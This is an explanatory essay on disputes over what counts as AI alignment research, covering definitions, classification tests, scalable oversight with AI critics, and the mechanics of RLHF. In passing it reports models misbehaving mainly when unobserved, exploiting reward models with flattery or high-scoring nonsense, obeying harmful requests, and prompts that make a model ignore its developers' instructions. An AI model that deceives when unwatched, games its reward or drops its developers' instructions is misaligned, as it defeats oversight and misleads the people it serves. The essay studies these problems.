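# Disputes over what counts as AI alignment research

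## What is alignment research, and why is the label disputed?

Alignment research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people intend. The name comes from a small community of researchers who feared that a machine far more intelligent than its makers might act against them. The term has since spread throughout the AI field, and textbooks on language models (programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece) now include a chapter on alignment.

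People who use the term "alignment research" disagree about what it covers. Some include almost any work that makes a chatbot serve its users better, while others include only work that bears on whether people could trust a very capable system they cannot easily check. Both groups usually contrast alignment with capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, whatever their use, but a good deal of work seems to advance both.

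### Ability and inclination

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do and how well it can do it. Its alignment is the degree to which it uses those capabilities as people intend. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that this distinction is mainly useful for describing AI systems, and that applying it to types of research causes much of the confusion over the label.

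GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an example of a system that was able but not willing. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text from the internet, so it did not reliably follow instructions. If a user asked for the French word for "apple", it might respond with more requests of the same kind, since web pages contain lists like that. But as David Krueger (2026) points out in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a user who typed the start of a word list, with "strawberry" next to "fraise", could expect GPT-3 to supply "pomme" when the list reached "apple". By contrast, a chatbot that tries to translate a poem into a language it has hardly seen, and produces nonsense, is willing but not able, because it lacks the knowledge.

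"Willing" is a figure of speech here, and it is unclear how far a language model has intentions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming model Codex, acknowledges this and proposes a test that avoids the word. It defines a model as misaligned if the model gives answer B where the user would prefer answer A, is capable of giving A, and is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model counts as capable if a well-chosen prompt, or extra training on far less data than the original training used, would bring the ability out. A model that fails because it lacks the ability is "just incompetent".

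The team then tried the definition on Codex with 158 short programming problems. Each problem came after three solved examples, either correct or subtly buggy, or after no examples at all. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, so it was evidently capable of better. The gap grew with the size of the model, and an explicit instruction to write correct code despite the bugs helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned. This seems plausible, though for the second condition they assumed, without testing, that a little training would teach the model to recognise the instruction. The conclusion also depends on the buggy examples not having simply confused the model. The researchers thought such confusion unlikely because the training data already contained plenty of poor code.

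This test already contains much of the later dispute. It depends on distinguishing between drawing out an ability that a model has and adding one that it lacks, which is hard in practice. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, still treats it as an open problem whether alignment training gives models new reasoning abilities or only elicits old ones. A model that is aligned by this test is also a better product. The OpenAI team wrote that a fully aligned Codex would always produce the best code it was capable of. Any software company would want that for commercial reasons alone.

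### A field, a stage of training and a property

"Alignment" can mean a property of a system, but it is also the name of a research field, which can include work that changes no system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was an early user of this second sense. His *AI alignment* (2015) included even attempts to estimate how quickly an AI might become more capable.

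Engineers often use "alignment" differently, to mean a stage in building a language model. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant, and many technical authors call some or all of post-training "alignment". *Beyond the Black Box* puts an "Alignment Stage" after a "Training Stage". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, also treats alignment as a separate phase and divides its methods into "instruction alignment" and "human preference alignment".

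Suppose a company makes three statements about a new model:

- "Forty of our researchers work on alignment." (the field)
- "The model finished alignment in June." (the stage)
- "The model is aligned." (the property)

The first two sentences could be true and the third false, since the forty researchers may be studying some other system, and models that have been through the alignment stage still misbehave. But a listener who hears the same word in all three will tend to take the first two as evidence for the third. Krueger describes a related confusion, in which researchers call a model "very aligned" because it looks that way to them, although showing that they are right is a separate and possibly harder problem. Krueger thinks such confusions all make the situation seem better than it is. That is probably true of company announcements. In arguments among researchers, someone can also make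 the opposite error by reserving the word for its most demanding sense and dismissing training that does improve how models behave.

Attempts at a common vocabulary have not settled the matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its glossary defines alignment as the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. According to a note beneath the glossary, other authors use definitions that are not equivalent, and the glossary does not prescribe how anyone else should use the terms.

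"AI safety" is the wider term, covering the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, and most writers treat alignment as one part of it. Casper and Mindermann divide technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, monitoring and intervening in running systems, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Alignment, as they use the term, falls mainly in the second. Writers also differ on how serious a harm must be for "AI safety" to apply. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about threats to human survival, uses "AI safety" for any safety issue, small or large.

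### How the label spread

In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote a research agenda called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its assigned goals, and how to specify beneficial goals formally. At about the same time Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was promoting research on "value alignment", a term that Yudkowsky credits to him. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell suggested that machines might learn what people value by watching them. For example, a household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns something about when coffee is desirable, without coming to want coffee itself.

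Yudkowsky's own definition was much broader, covering the whole topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. The word "alignment" was meant to suggest pointing a rocket in the right direction. Yudkowsky disliked "AI safety" because it implied a separate speciality, whereas engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of building bridges that stay up. The point about engineering is fair, but the definition gives the field no clear boundary. Anyone who believes that more capable AI will lead to good outcomes could use it to claim to be doing alignment research.

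Other researchers in those years avoided the word or gave it less prominence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called for work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2016), and wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". An open letter based on their document collected over 8,000 signatures. In the same year, Dario Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which treated the subject as a problem of accidents in ordinary machine learning. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

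The best-known narrow definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (April 2018). He called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared it to a human assistant who buys apples because they think the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Teaching the assistant more about the operator's tastes, or about the world, would make the assistant better but not more aligned. The definition also excludes the problem of working out what is right, and techniques for confining an AI whose aims differ from its operator's. Christiano called it "extremely imprecise" and accepted that a broader definition would be defensible. The narrow notion is now usually called "intent alignment".

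Small differences in wording can change which systems count as aligned. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Jan Leike and colleagues, stated the problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The assistant with the apples meets Christiano's definition but not this one, because behaving as the user intends takes competence as well as good will.

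GPT-3 made the problem practical for people who had never worried about superintelligence. The model could already do many useful things, but a company that wanted to sell it had to get it to do them on request. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both released in 2022, followed instructions much better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023) surveyed the data, training methods and tests behind such assistants, which it called "alignment technologies". According to Krueger, AI researchers had begun to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, which is different from getting them to want to do it.

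Some authors have since broadened the term further. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) has a category called "General Capability Alignment", which includes keeping a model's knowledge up to date and helping it generalise across tasks. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue for a wider conception, and the first dimension they propose is competence, meaning the knowledge, skills or behaviours a model needs for its intended purpose. Christiano's definition excludes knowledge and ability. A project to teach a model more medicine would therefore count as alignment research under the broader definitions but as capabilities research under narrower ones like Christiano's.

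### The work in dispute

Most arguments about the label concern four kinds of work. The first consists of two post-training methods, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instruction tuning trains a language model further on examples of instructions and good responses. RLHF trains it to produce outputs that score highly with a second model, which is built to predict human preferences. Ngo observes that RLHF makes language models both more obedient and more capable of carrying out tasks coherently.

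Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, regardless of whether it tends to do so. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The tests do not themselves change the model, and Casper and Mindermann classify them as risk assessment, separate from the work of building trustworthy systems.

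Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers hope to use it to identify a model's goals, which its behaviour may not reveal. Ngo notes that the same techniques can extract more capable behaviour, for instance through activation steering, in which researchers adjust the network's internal signals while it runs.

General reliability work tries to make systems err less often and handle unfamiliar inputs better. Unreliable systems can do harm, and they are also hard to sell. Doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and Casper and Mindermann say that progress in these areas enables innovation as much as it protects against harm.

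### What depends on the label

The dispute matters because the label "alignment" carries approval. Many people enter the field because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they use "alignment" for work that reduces the danger and "capabilities" for work that may hasten it. Researchers therefore have a reason to want the "alignment" label for their own projects.

The label also affects what gets funded. *AI alignment topics*, an undated note by Christiano on what a pool of funding would support, defines alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". That phrase alone would have excluded very little. Christiano also required that the work advance alignment more than it advances AI in general, and that it address risks to the long-run course of society, not short-term problems. A funder who relied on the word "alignment" alone could end up paying for ordinary product development.

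Finally, people use the label in claims about how much alignment research is being done. Casper and Mindermann write that investments in AI capabilities continue to outpace safety efforts, but the size of any such gap depends on whether post-training counts as safety or capabilities work. Ngo identifies a further problem with counting researchers, which is that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise. Ngo calls this applications research, and counting all of it as capabilities work makes alignment look smaller by comparison than it is. Counting papers by keyword can make alignment look larger than it is. Machine-translation researchers used "alignment" for matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of its English version long before anyone worried about the intentions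 of language models, and a careless search will include their papers.

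## By what test could work be classed as alignment or capabilities research?

Anyone who counts alignment papers or researchers has to decide which ones qualify. People have proposed four kinds of test. One is based on the researcher's aims, another on the work's results, a third on whether the work improves safety more than it improves capabilities, and the fourth on the kind of question the work addresses, regardless of aims or results. All four classify easy cases correctly, such as the design of a faster chip, but each also seems to misclassify some work.

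### What the researcher is trying to do

The simplest test classes research by its main goal. Alignment research aims to find out how to make AIs aligned, and capabilities research aims to make them more capable. Researchers usually state their goals, and they know them better than they can predict the long-run consequences of their work. Supporters value the test mainly as career advice. Some people work on designing a training run that would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. Supporters would like them to ask instead whether such a system would be aligned if their colleagues built it with today's methods.

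The intention test is hard to apply to people who aim to advance neither alignment nor capabilities. Many interpretability researchers simply want to know how neural networks work. Ngo, who rejects the test, gave the example of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. Someone could read all of Olah's papers and still not know whether Olah does alignment research, because under the test the answer depends on how much of Olah's motivation is curiosity and how much is concern about alignment. Supporters can reply that pure curiosity produces basic science, which belongs to neither category. That is consistent, but it means that two identical papers could fall into different categories if they were written for different reasons.

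A harder case is a team that trains a model more powerful than any before it in order to learn about alignment by studying it. Ngo suspected that some staff who scale up models at the AI company Anthropic see their work this way. Under the intention test, this work counts as alignment research, although its immediate product is a more capable model. Ngo also worried that funders who applied the test would reward applicants for using the right phrases. A supporter of the test agreed that funders should judge a proposal by its usefulness, whatever the applicant's motives. That seems right, but the test is then useful mainly to researchers choosing their own projects.

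### What the work leads to

The usual alternative is to classify work by its results. Work is then alignment research to the extent that people can use it to make AIs more aligned, and capabilities research to the extent that they can use it to make AIs more capable.

One proposed test is how work affects an AI's ability to achieve the goals it might have. Work adds capability if it makes goals easier for the AI to achieve, averaged over all possible goals. It adds alignment if it makes goals the operator does not want harder to achieve, relative to the rest. A company's mission statement mostly adds alignment, since it makes other aims harder for the staff to pursue. But it also helps the company achieve every goal that fits some reading of the statement, so its effect is mixed.

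In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo raises three objections to sorting research by its impact. The first is that impact is very hard to predict, because important research tends to connect distant subjects. Physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that cover all living things. A real advance in understanding neural networks would probably help with many things at once.

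Ngo finds the same pattern within alignment research. Some researchers work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information that a model has learned but its outputs don't show. Their methods could help people catch a deceptive model, and could also recover whatever AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has learned about protein folding. MIRI kept its "agent foundations" research, a mathematical study of what goals and agents are, partly secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

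This objection is strong when someone has to classify a new project, but weaker for old projects, whose consequences people can at least look for. Even then, they have to estimate what would have happened without the project, which is why researchers still argue over Christiano's defence of the early work on RLHF.

Ngo also objects that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone expects alignment to be, the more of the existing research they will consider useless or harmful. Yudkowsky thinks this of most of it, Christiano is much more positive, and many researchers with closer ties to mainstream machine learning are even more inclusive. Two people could agree about a method's effects, for example that it makes models both more obedient and more capable, and still disagree about whether those effects are good. Since the label "alignment" implies approval,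 they are likely to disagree about whether to apply it too.

Ngo's remaining objection is that applications research fits neither category. For example, a program that finds cracks in railway track neither brings AGI closer nor makes it safer. He calls some published comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers "very misleading" because so much machine learning research is of this kind. The effects test can still be used if it allows "neither" as an answer.

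Some people reject the idea of two separate categories for a different reason. If "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, alignment research is part of capabilities research by definition, because people want AIs that do what they intend. Proponents of this view add that alignment is a very small part of capabilities research. Faster chips, the software that runs neural networks on them, and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) all count as capabilities progress but not as alignment progress.

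They also deny that companies will solve every alignment problem while developing a good product. If future AIs learn from rewards, somewhat as people learn from pleasure and pain, someone would have to find a reward scheme that makes an AI honest and kind. But a company could build a very competent AI without one, just as some human sociopaths are very competent. Such an AI would be profitable for as long as its owners could contain it.

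Whether the overlap is small depends on how one defines alignment. GPT-4 did what users asked more reliably than GPT-3, and much of the improvement plausibly came from training it with more computing power. If alignment means doing what the user intends, then making faster chips looks like alignment work. The usual reply is that people who fear a catastrophe should leave aside any problem that others will solve anyway. This is sensible advice, but it replaces the original test with a comparison between what a project achieves and what would have happened without it.

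### Whether safety gains more than capabilities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose a procedure for comparing how research affects safety and general capabilities. ("X-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction.) They argue that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model may avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage, and being knowledgeable does not make it honest or kind. So if a researcher improves a model's safety score by making the model more intelligent, it is unclear whether anyone is safer. They call unintended gains in general capabilities "capabilities externalities". They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers try to leave general capabilities unchanged.

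In practice, the researcher measures performance on the safety goal, such as how well a model resists inputs designed to fool it. The researcher also measures something that tracks general capability, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by improving accuracy. But other methods improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy, and these pass the test. Later researchers applied a statistical version of the comparison to whole safety benchmarks.

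The procedure can also divide what looks like a single goal. A model may become more truthful by getting more facts right, by better judging how confident to be, or by becoming more honest. Getting more facts right is a gain in general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They are also wary of training on user preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

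The test has the advantage that a project can fail it. It is less exact than the word "ratio" implies, because gains in anomaly detection and gains on ImageNet have no common unit. It is also hard to apply to work that produces no model to measure. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, has an appendix in which the researchers answer a questionnaire about the safety-capabilities balance of their own work. They wrote that their paper would hasten general capabilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. This is believable, but the people making the claim have the most interest in the result.

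A more serious problem is that work can advance alignment far more than capabilities and still leave too little time to finish aligning AGI. Suppose that alignment will take 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of these, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, regardless of how many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Now suppose that a new method completes all 900 of the parallel person-years at once, but also brings AGI two years closer. The four long projects will then finish a year after AGI arrives.

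The numbers are invented, and real research does not divide so neatly, but the example shows that a project can advance alignment more than capabilities and still make the outcome worse, if some of the necessary work cannot be hurried. People who expect alignment to need new theory that takes decades to develop therefore tend to distrust the argument that a project does more for alignment than for capabilities. The stricter advice to avoid capability gains altogether would meet their concern, but it would also rule out much useful work.

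TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can), suggests dropping the argument over what is "real alignment". TW123 thinks people in that argument are often really asking whether someone deserves praise for doing the research. TW123 would instead ask whether the work has a chance of reducing existential risk, after allowing for any harm from speeding up AI, and whether the market, governments and the pursuit of status would fail to produce enough of it on their own. These seem better questions for a funder than whether a project is alignment research. They don't define a field, though, because the same experiment would stop qualifying once customers were willing to pay enough for the market to supply it.

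### The character of the work

Ngo proposes judging research by two traits visible in the work itself, one of which is a focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning research aims to improve average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a model's worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally all software engineers would build secure systems, but in practice security takes different skills and tends to be neglected unless it is some team's main priority.

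Rare failures are also hard to study. People can search for them by attacking the model, but they will find only the failures they are clever enough to provoke. Proving mathematically that a model will not misbehave would be better, but Ngo thinks proving any property of much interest would require major breakthroughs.

The second trait is an effort to understand how models think. Ngo first distinguishes engineering, which aims to make things work, from science, which aims to find out how they work. He considers "science" too broad a criterion because research on optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network during training) would mostly lead to better optimisers rather than a better understanding of the networks they produce. So he narrows it to the study of cognition as opposed to behaviour.

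Ngo takes this contrast from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that science could describe only the behaviour of people and animals, not their mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that patterns of stimulus and response could not explain how people understand an endless range of new sentences, and field researchers such as Jane Goodall saw animals behave in ways that did not fit the theory. Ngo thinks machine learning is now where psychology was in the 1950s. Knowing how training data shapes behaviour may be enough to predict a system with one narrow task, but a model that behaves consistently across many tasks is hard to predict without some idea of what goes on inside it. On this view, the alignment problem is largely that behaviour does not reveal motives.

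Combining the two traits gives a grid with nine cells, and Ngo puts one example in each. His "pessimistic case" falls between the average and worst cases. The short descriptions below explain his examples.

| | Engineering | Science of behaviour | Science of cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average case** | *Scaling*: training larger models with more data and computing power | *Optimisation science*: studying how training procedures affect performance | *Concept-based interpretability*: looking inside a network for concepts that people chose in advance |
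| **Pessimistic case** | *RLHF*: training a model towards outputs that people prefer | *Scalable oversight*: finding ways to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check | *Mechanistic interpretability*: working out the actual computations in a network |
| **Worst case** | *Adversarial robustness*: making models withstand inputs designed to cause failure | *AI control*: designing safeguards that hold even if the model tries to defeat them | *Agent foundations*: developing a mathematical theory of goals and agents |

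Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top-left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner, with a spectrum between them. He admits that the placements are subjective. For instance, scientists have studied adversarial inputs rigorously, but he lists adversarial robustness under engineering because the best defences are improvised fixes. He also expects the examples to change. Adversarial inputs used to be pictures that image models misclassified but now include prompts that make a language model ignore its developers' instructions.

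The definition has some attractive consequences. A curious researcher with no interest in alignment can still do alignment research, and a company cannot make scaling count as alignment research by declaring good motives. The definition also explains why RLHF is so contentious, since RLHF doesn't fit clearly into any one category.

But the grid does not remove the need to consider effects. Suppose that a theorist working on agent foundations discovers a precise account of how agents pursue goals, and that engineers first use it to build much more powerful agents. Ngo's definition would make the theorist's work a central example of alignment research, although fear of this outcome led MIRI to keep its work secret. Others doubt that agent foundations can produce results in time to matter, and see no benefit in moving people there from scalable oversight. Ngo accepted in discussion that a project's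 place on the spectrum should also depend on whether it is feasible. But judging feasibility requires predicting results, and he had abandoned the effects test because results are hard to predict.

A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* thought Ngo's approach was heading in the right direction, but proposed changes to both axes. The reviewer would ask whether research explains underlying mechanisms rather than whether it concerns cognition, because a paper can study a network's internals and still report only that changing some setting improves the score. The reviewer would also replace the worst-case criterion with whether a method is robust or fragile. A fragile method is enough where people can tolerate failures and make repairs after each one, but a robust method is necessary where even one failure is too many. This second distinction seems clearer than Ngo's, which leaves open what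 the "average" is an average of.

The reviewer then added two axes. The first is whether the research deals with people as well as AIs, since aligning an AI with a person requires some account of what that person wants, and people are often confused about what they want. The second is whether the research makes precise, preferably mathematical, statements. Precision is not sufficient, because "scaling laws", which predict how performance improves with size, are precise but do not explain why it improves. The reviewer conceded that research with all these virtues can advance capabilities too. The argument for preferring it is that superficial and fragile methods are often enough to advance capabilities but are unlikely to be enough for alignment.

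In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University also uses two axes, but they concern evidence. Navaie argues that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do certain things, even under pressure. Mainstream research also reports average performance, while alignment research has to put a limit on how bad the worst outcomes could be. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, an alignment researcher should be most interested in the remaining 0.1%.

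Navaie treats the two axes as independent. A study that optimised for the worst case but reported only its successes would do well on the second axis and badly on the first. The opposite would be true of a study that set out to show that a hazard is absent but gave only the average result of its attacks on the model.

Navaie's worst-case axis is close to Ngo's, but Navaie's other axis is quite different. Ngo favours research that looks inside the model. Navaie has no such preference, so a programme of purely behavioural tests could do well on both of Navaie's axes if it searched hard enough for failures and reported them properly.

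Navaie also checked ten published papers for signs of good practice. Four were about RLHF, three about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. Only the four red-teaming, safety evaluation and robustness papers, whose subject is such testing, reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, though Navaie calls this a deliberately low bar.

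Navaie did all the scoring alone and presents the results as a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers. With only ten papers, the 95% interval for worst-case reporting runs from about 17% to 69%, and the observed rate of zero for independent checks is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. If a paper had to include worst-case evidence to count as alignment research, six of the ten would not qualify, but Navaie treats them as alignment papers that fall short. His axes set a standard for good alignment research, so he needed another way to decide which papers to hold to it.

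Ngo has since become more doubtful about the whole vocabulary. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, from February 2026, he listed "alignment research" among the concepts he considers vague or confused enough to make it hard to think clearly about AGI. The list also includes "AGI timelines" and "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He had already called the concept of alignment research "fairly confused" in 2024, and offered a definition mainly because he did not expect people to stop using the term.

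### AI critics under each test

The same piece of work can be classed very differently depending on the test, as research on scalable oversight shows. This research aims to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them on most of the relevant skills. One approach is to train an AI critic to point out errors in another model's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, which was built on GPT-4.

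The CriticGPT team paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. Critic models commented on the code, and the contractors rated the comments. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critic had found a real bug. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

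CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, contractors preferred the AI's comments to human ones 63% of the time. The AI critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

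McAleese and colleagues' work was alignment research by intention. It came from OpenAI's "superalignment" team and aimed to preserve human oversight as models become too capable for experts to check. But others have used closely related methods to improve accuracy. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model answers questions and criticises its own answers, and is then trained on the examples that pass a check against the known solutions. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to make better use of a critic's feedback on scientific questions. With this training, one small model's average accuracy after receiving feedback rose from 38% to 51%. Judged by intention, both papers would probably count as capabilities research, although their techniques overlap heavily with OpenAI's.

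Judged by its effects, work on critics belongs in both categories. CriticGPT-style critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless". Ngo cites this result as a sign that scalable oversight will become important for producing good training data, as people find it harder to label a model's outputs correctly without help. More recent work presented as scalable oversight directly connects supervision to improving models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic challenges a stronger model's solution, and a weaker judge uses the exchange to set the stronger model's training reward. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that criticism from a weaker model improves a stronger one on tests of reasoning and alignment. It would be hard to improve the supervision in these experiments without also improving the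 model.

Critics fall somewhere in the middle on the character tests. Ngo's grid lists scalable oversight under the pessimistic case and the science of behaviour, since a critic examines a model's answers rather than its internal workings. On Navaie's axes, the OpenAI study mostly shows the presence of an ability, finding bugs, and cannot show that no serious bug remains. The study leans towards the worst case because the researchers asked contractors for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this.

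The safety-capabilities balance is the hardest to settle, because it depends on which effects are counted. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT at catching planted bugs. Training specifically for criticism therefore improved oversight with far less computing power than scaling would have required, which counts in its favour if only the critic is considered. But if a company uses the critic to correct its training data, the next model will probably write better code, and that capability gain should be counted too.

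TW123's question about incentives has a similar answer. Companies will pay for cleaner training data without encouragement from people worried about catastrophe, but they may have less reason to pay for oversight of models that no expert can check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies do not publish everything they do, so this is weak evidence about how they use critics. If companies use critics mainly to make better products, the balance will favour capabilities, even though the original experiment has not changed.

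## Are RLHF and instruction tuning alignment research?

Instruction tuning and RLHF are the most familiar disputed cases, because developers used them to build assistants like ChatGPT. People who count them as alignment research point out that both methods make a model do what its users ask. Critics reply that the training rewards answers that look good, and that any software company would pay for such training anyway. Much of the disagreement is about what the training rewards.

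### How the two methods work

Instruction tuning trains a model to predict a good response, given an instruction. The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis on post-training, gives the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For an instruction $I$ and a response consisting of the tokens $C_1$ to $C_n$, the loss is

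$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(C_j \mid I, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to every token of the example response. Pre-training uses the same kind of loss, so instruction tuning differs from it mainly in the data.

RLHF adds human judgements, which are often easier to provide than written examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early use of RLHF to make a language model follow many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it in three steps.

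In the first step, instruction tuning, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with those responses.

In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and did so for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r$. If the contractor preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, the loss for that pair is

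$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a contractor would prefer the first response. Training pushes the reward model to give higher scores to the responses contractors prefer.

In the third step, the instruction-tuned model answered prompts from customers, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the model to increase

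$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the probability that the model from the first step gives to it. The second term penalizes drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model makes mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

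Suppose a user asks for comments on a job application, and the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that a contractor would prefer A. The loss is 0.20 if the contractor preferred A and 1.70 if the contractor preferred B, and in the second case training will change the scores more.

Now suppose that answer C, which is full of flattery, scores 2.5, and that $\beta$ is 0.2. The model in training has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write A, and 10,000 times as likely to write C. The penalties are about 0.6 for A and 1.8 for C, so A's score falls to 1.4 and C's to 0.7. A, the better answer, ends up with the higher score only because the starting model rarely wrote flattery, and C would have scored higher if the starting model had flattered people often.

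### InstructGPT and FLAN

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment research from the start. The work came from OpenAI's alignment team, and the authors included Christiano and Leike, whose definitions of alignment had helped shape the field. The paper called the objective of predicting web text "misaligned" because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. It also described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, and argued that testing it on a real product would show the researchers what worked.

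The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instruction-following. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

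The results on harm were less impressive. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. During training, the team had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, so it was predictable that the model would obey harmful requests.

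Six months earlier, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had published a similar method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), but their aim was to improve "zero-shot" performance, meaning performance on a task without worked examples in the prompt. They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction. They then tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. To check that FLAN had learned more than the training tasks, they tested it only on types of task left out of its training. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

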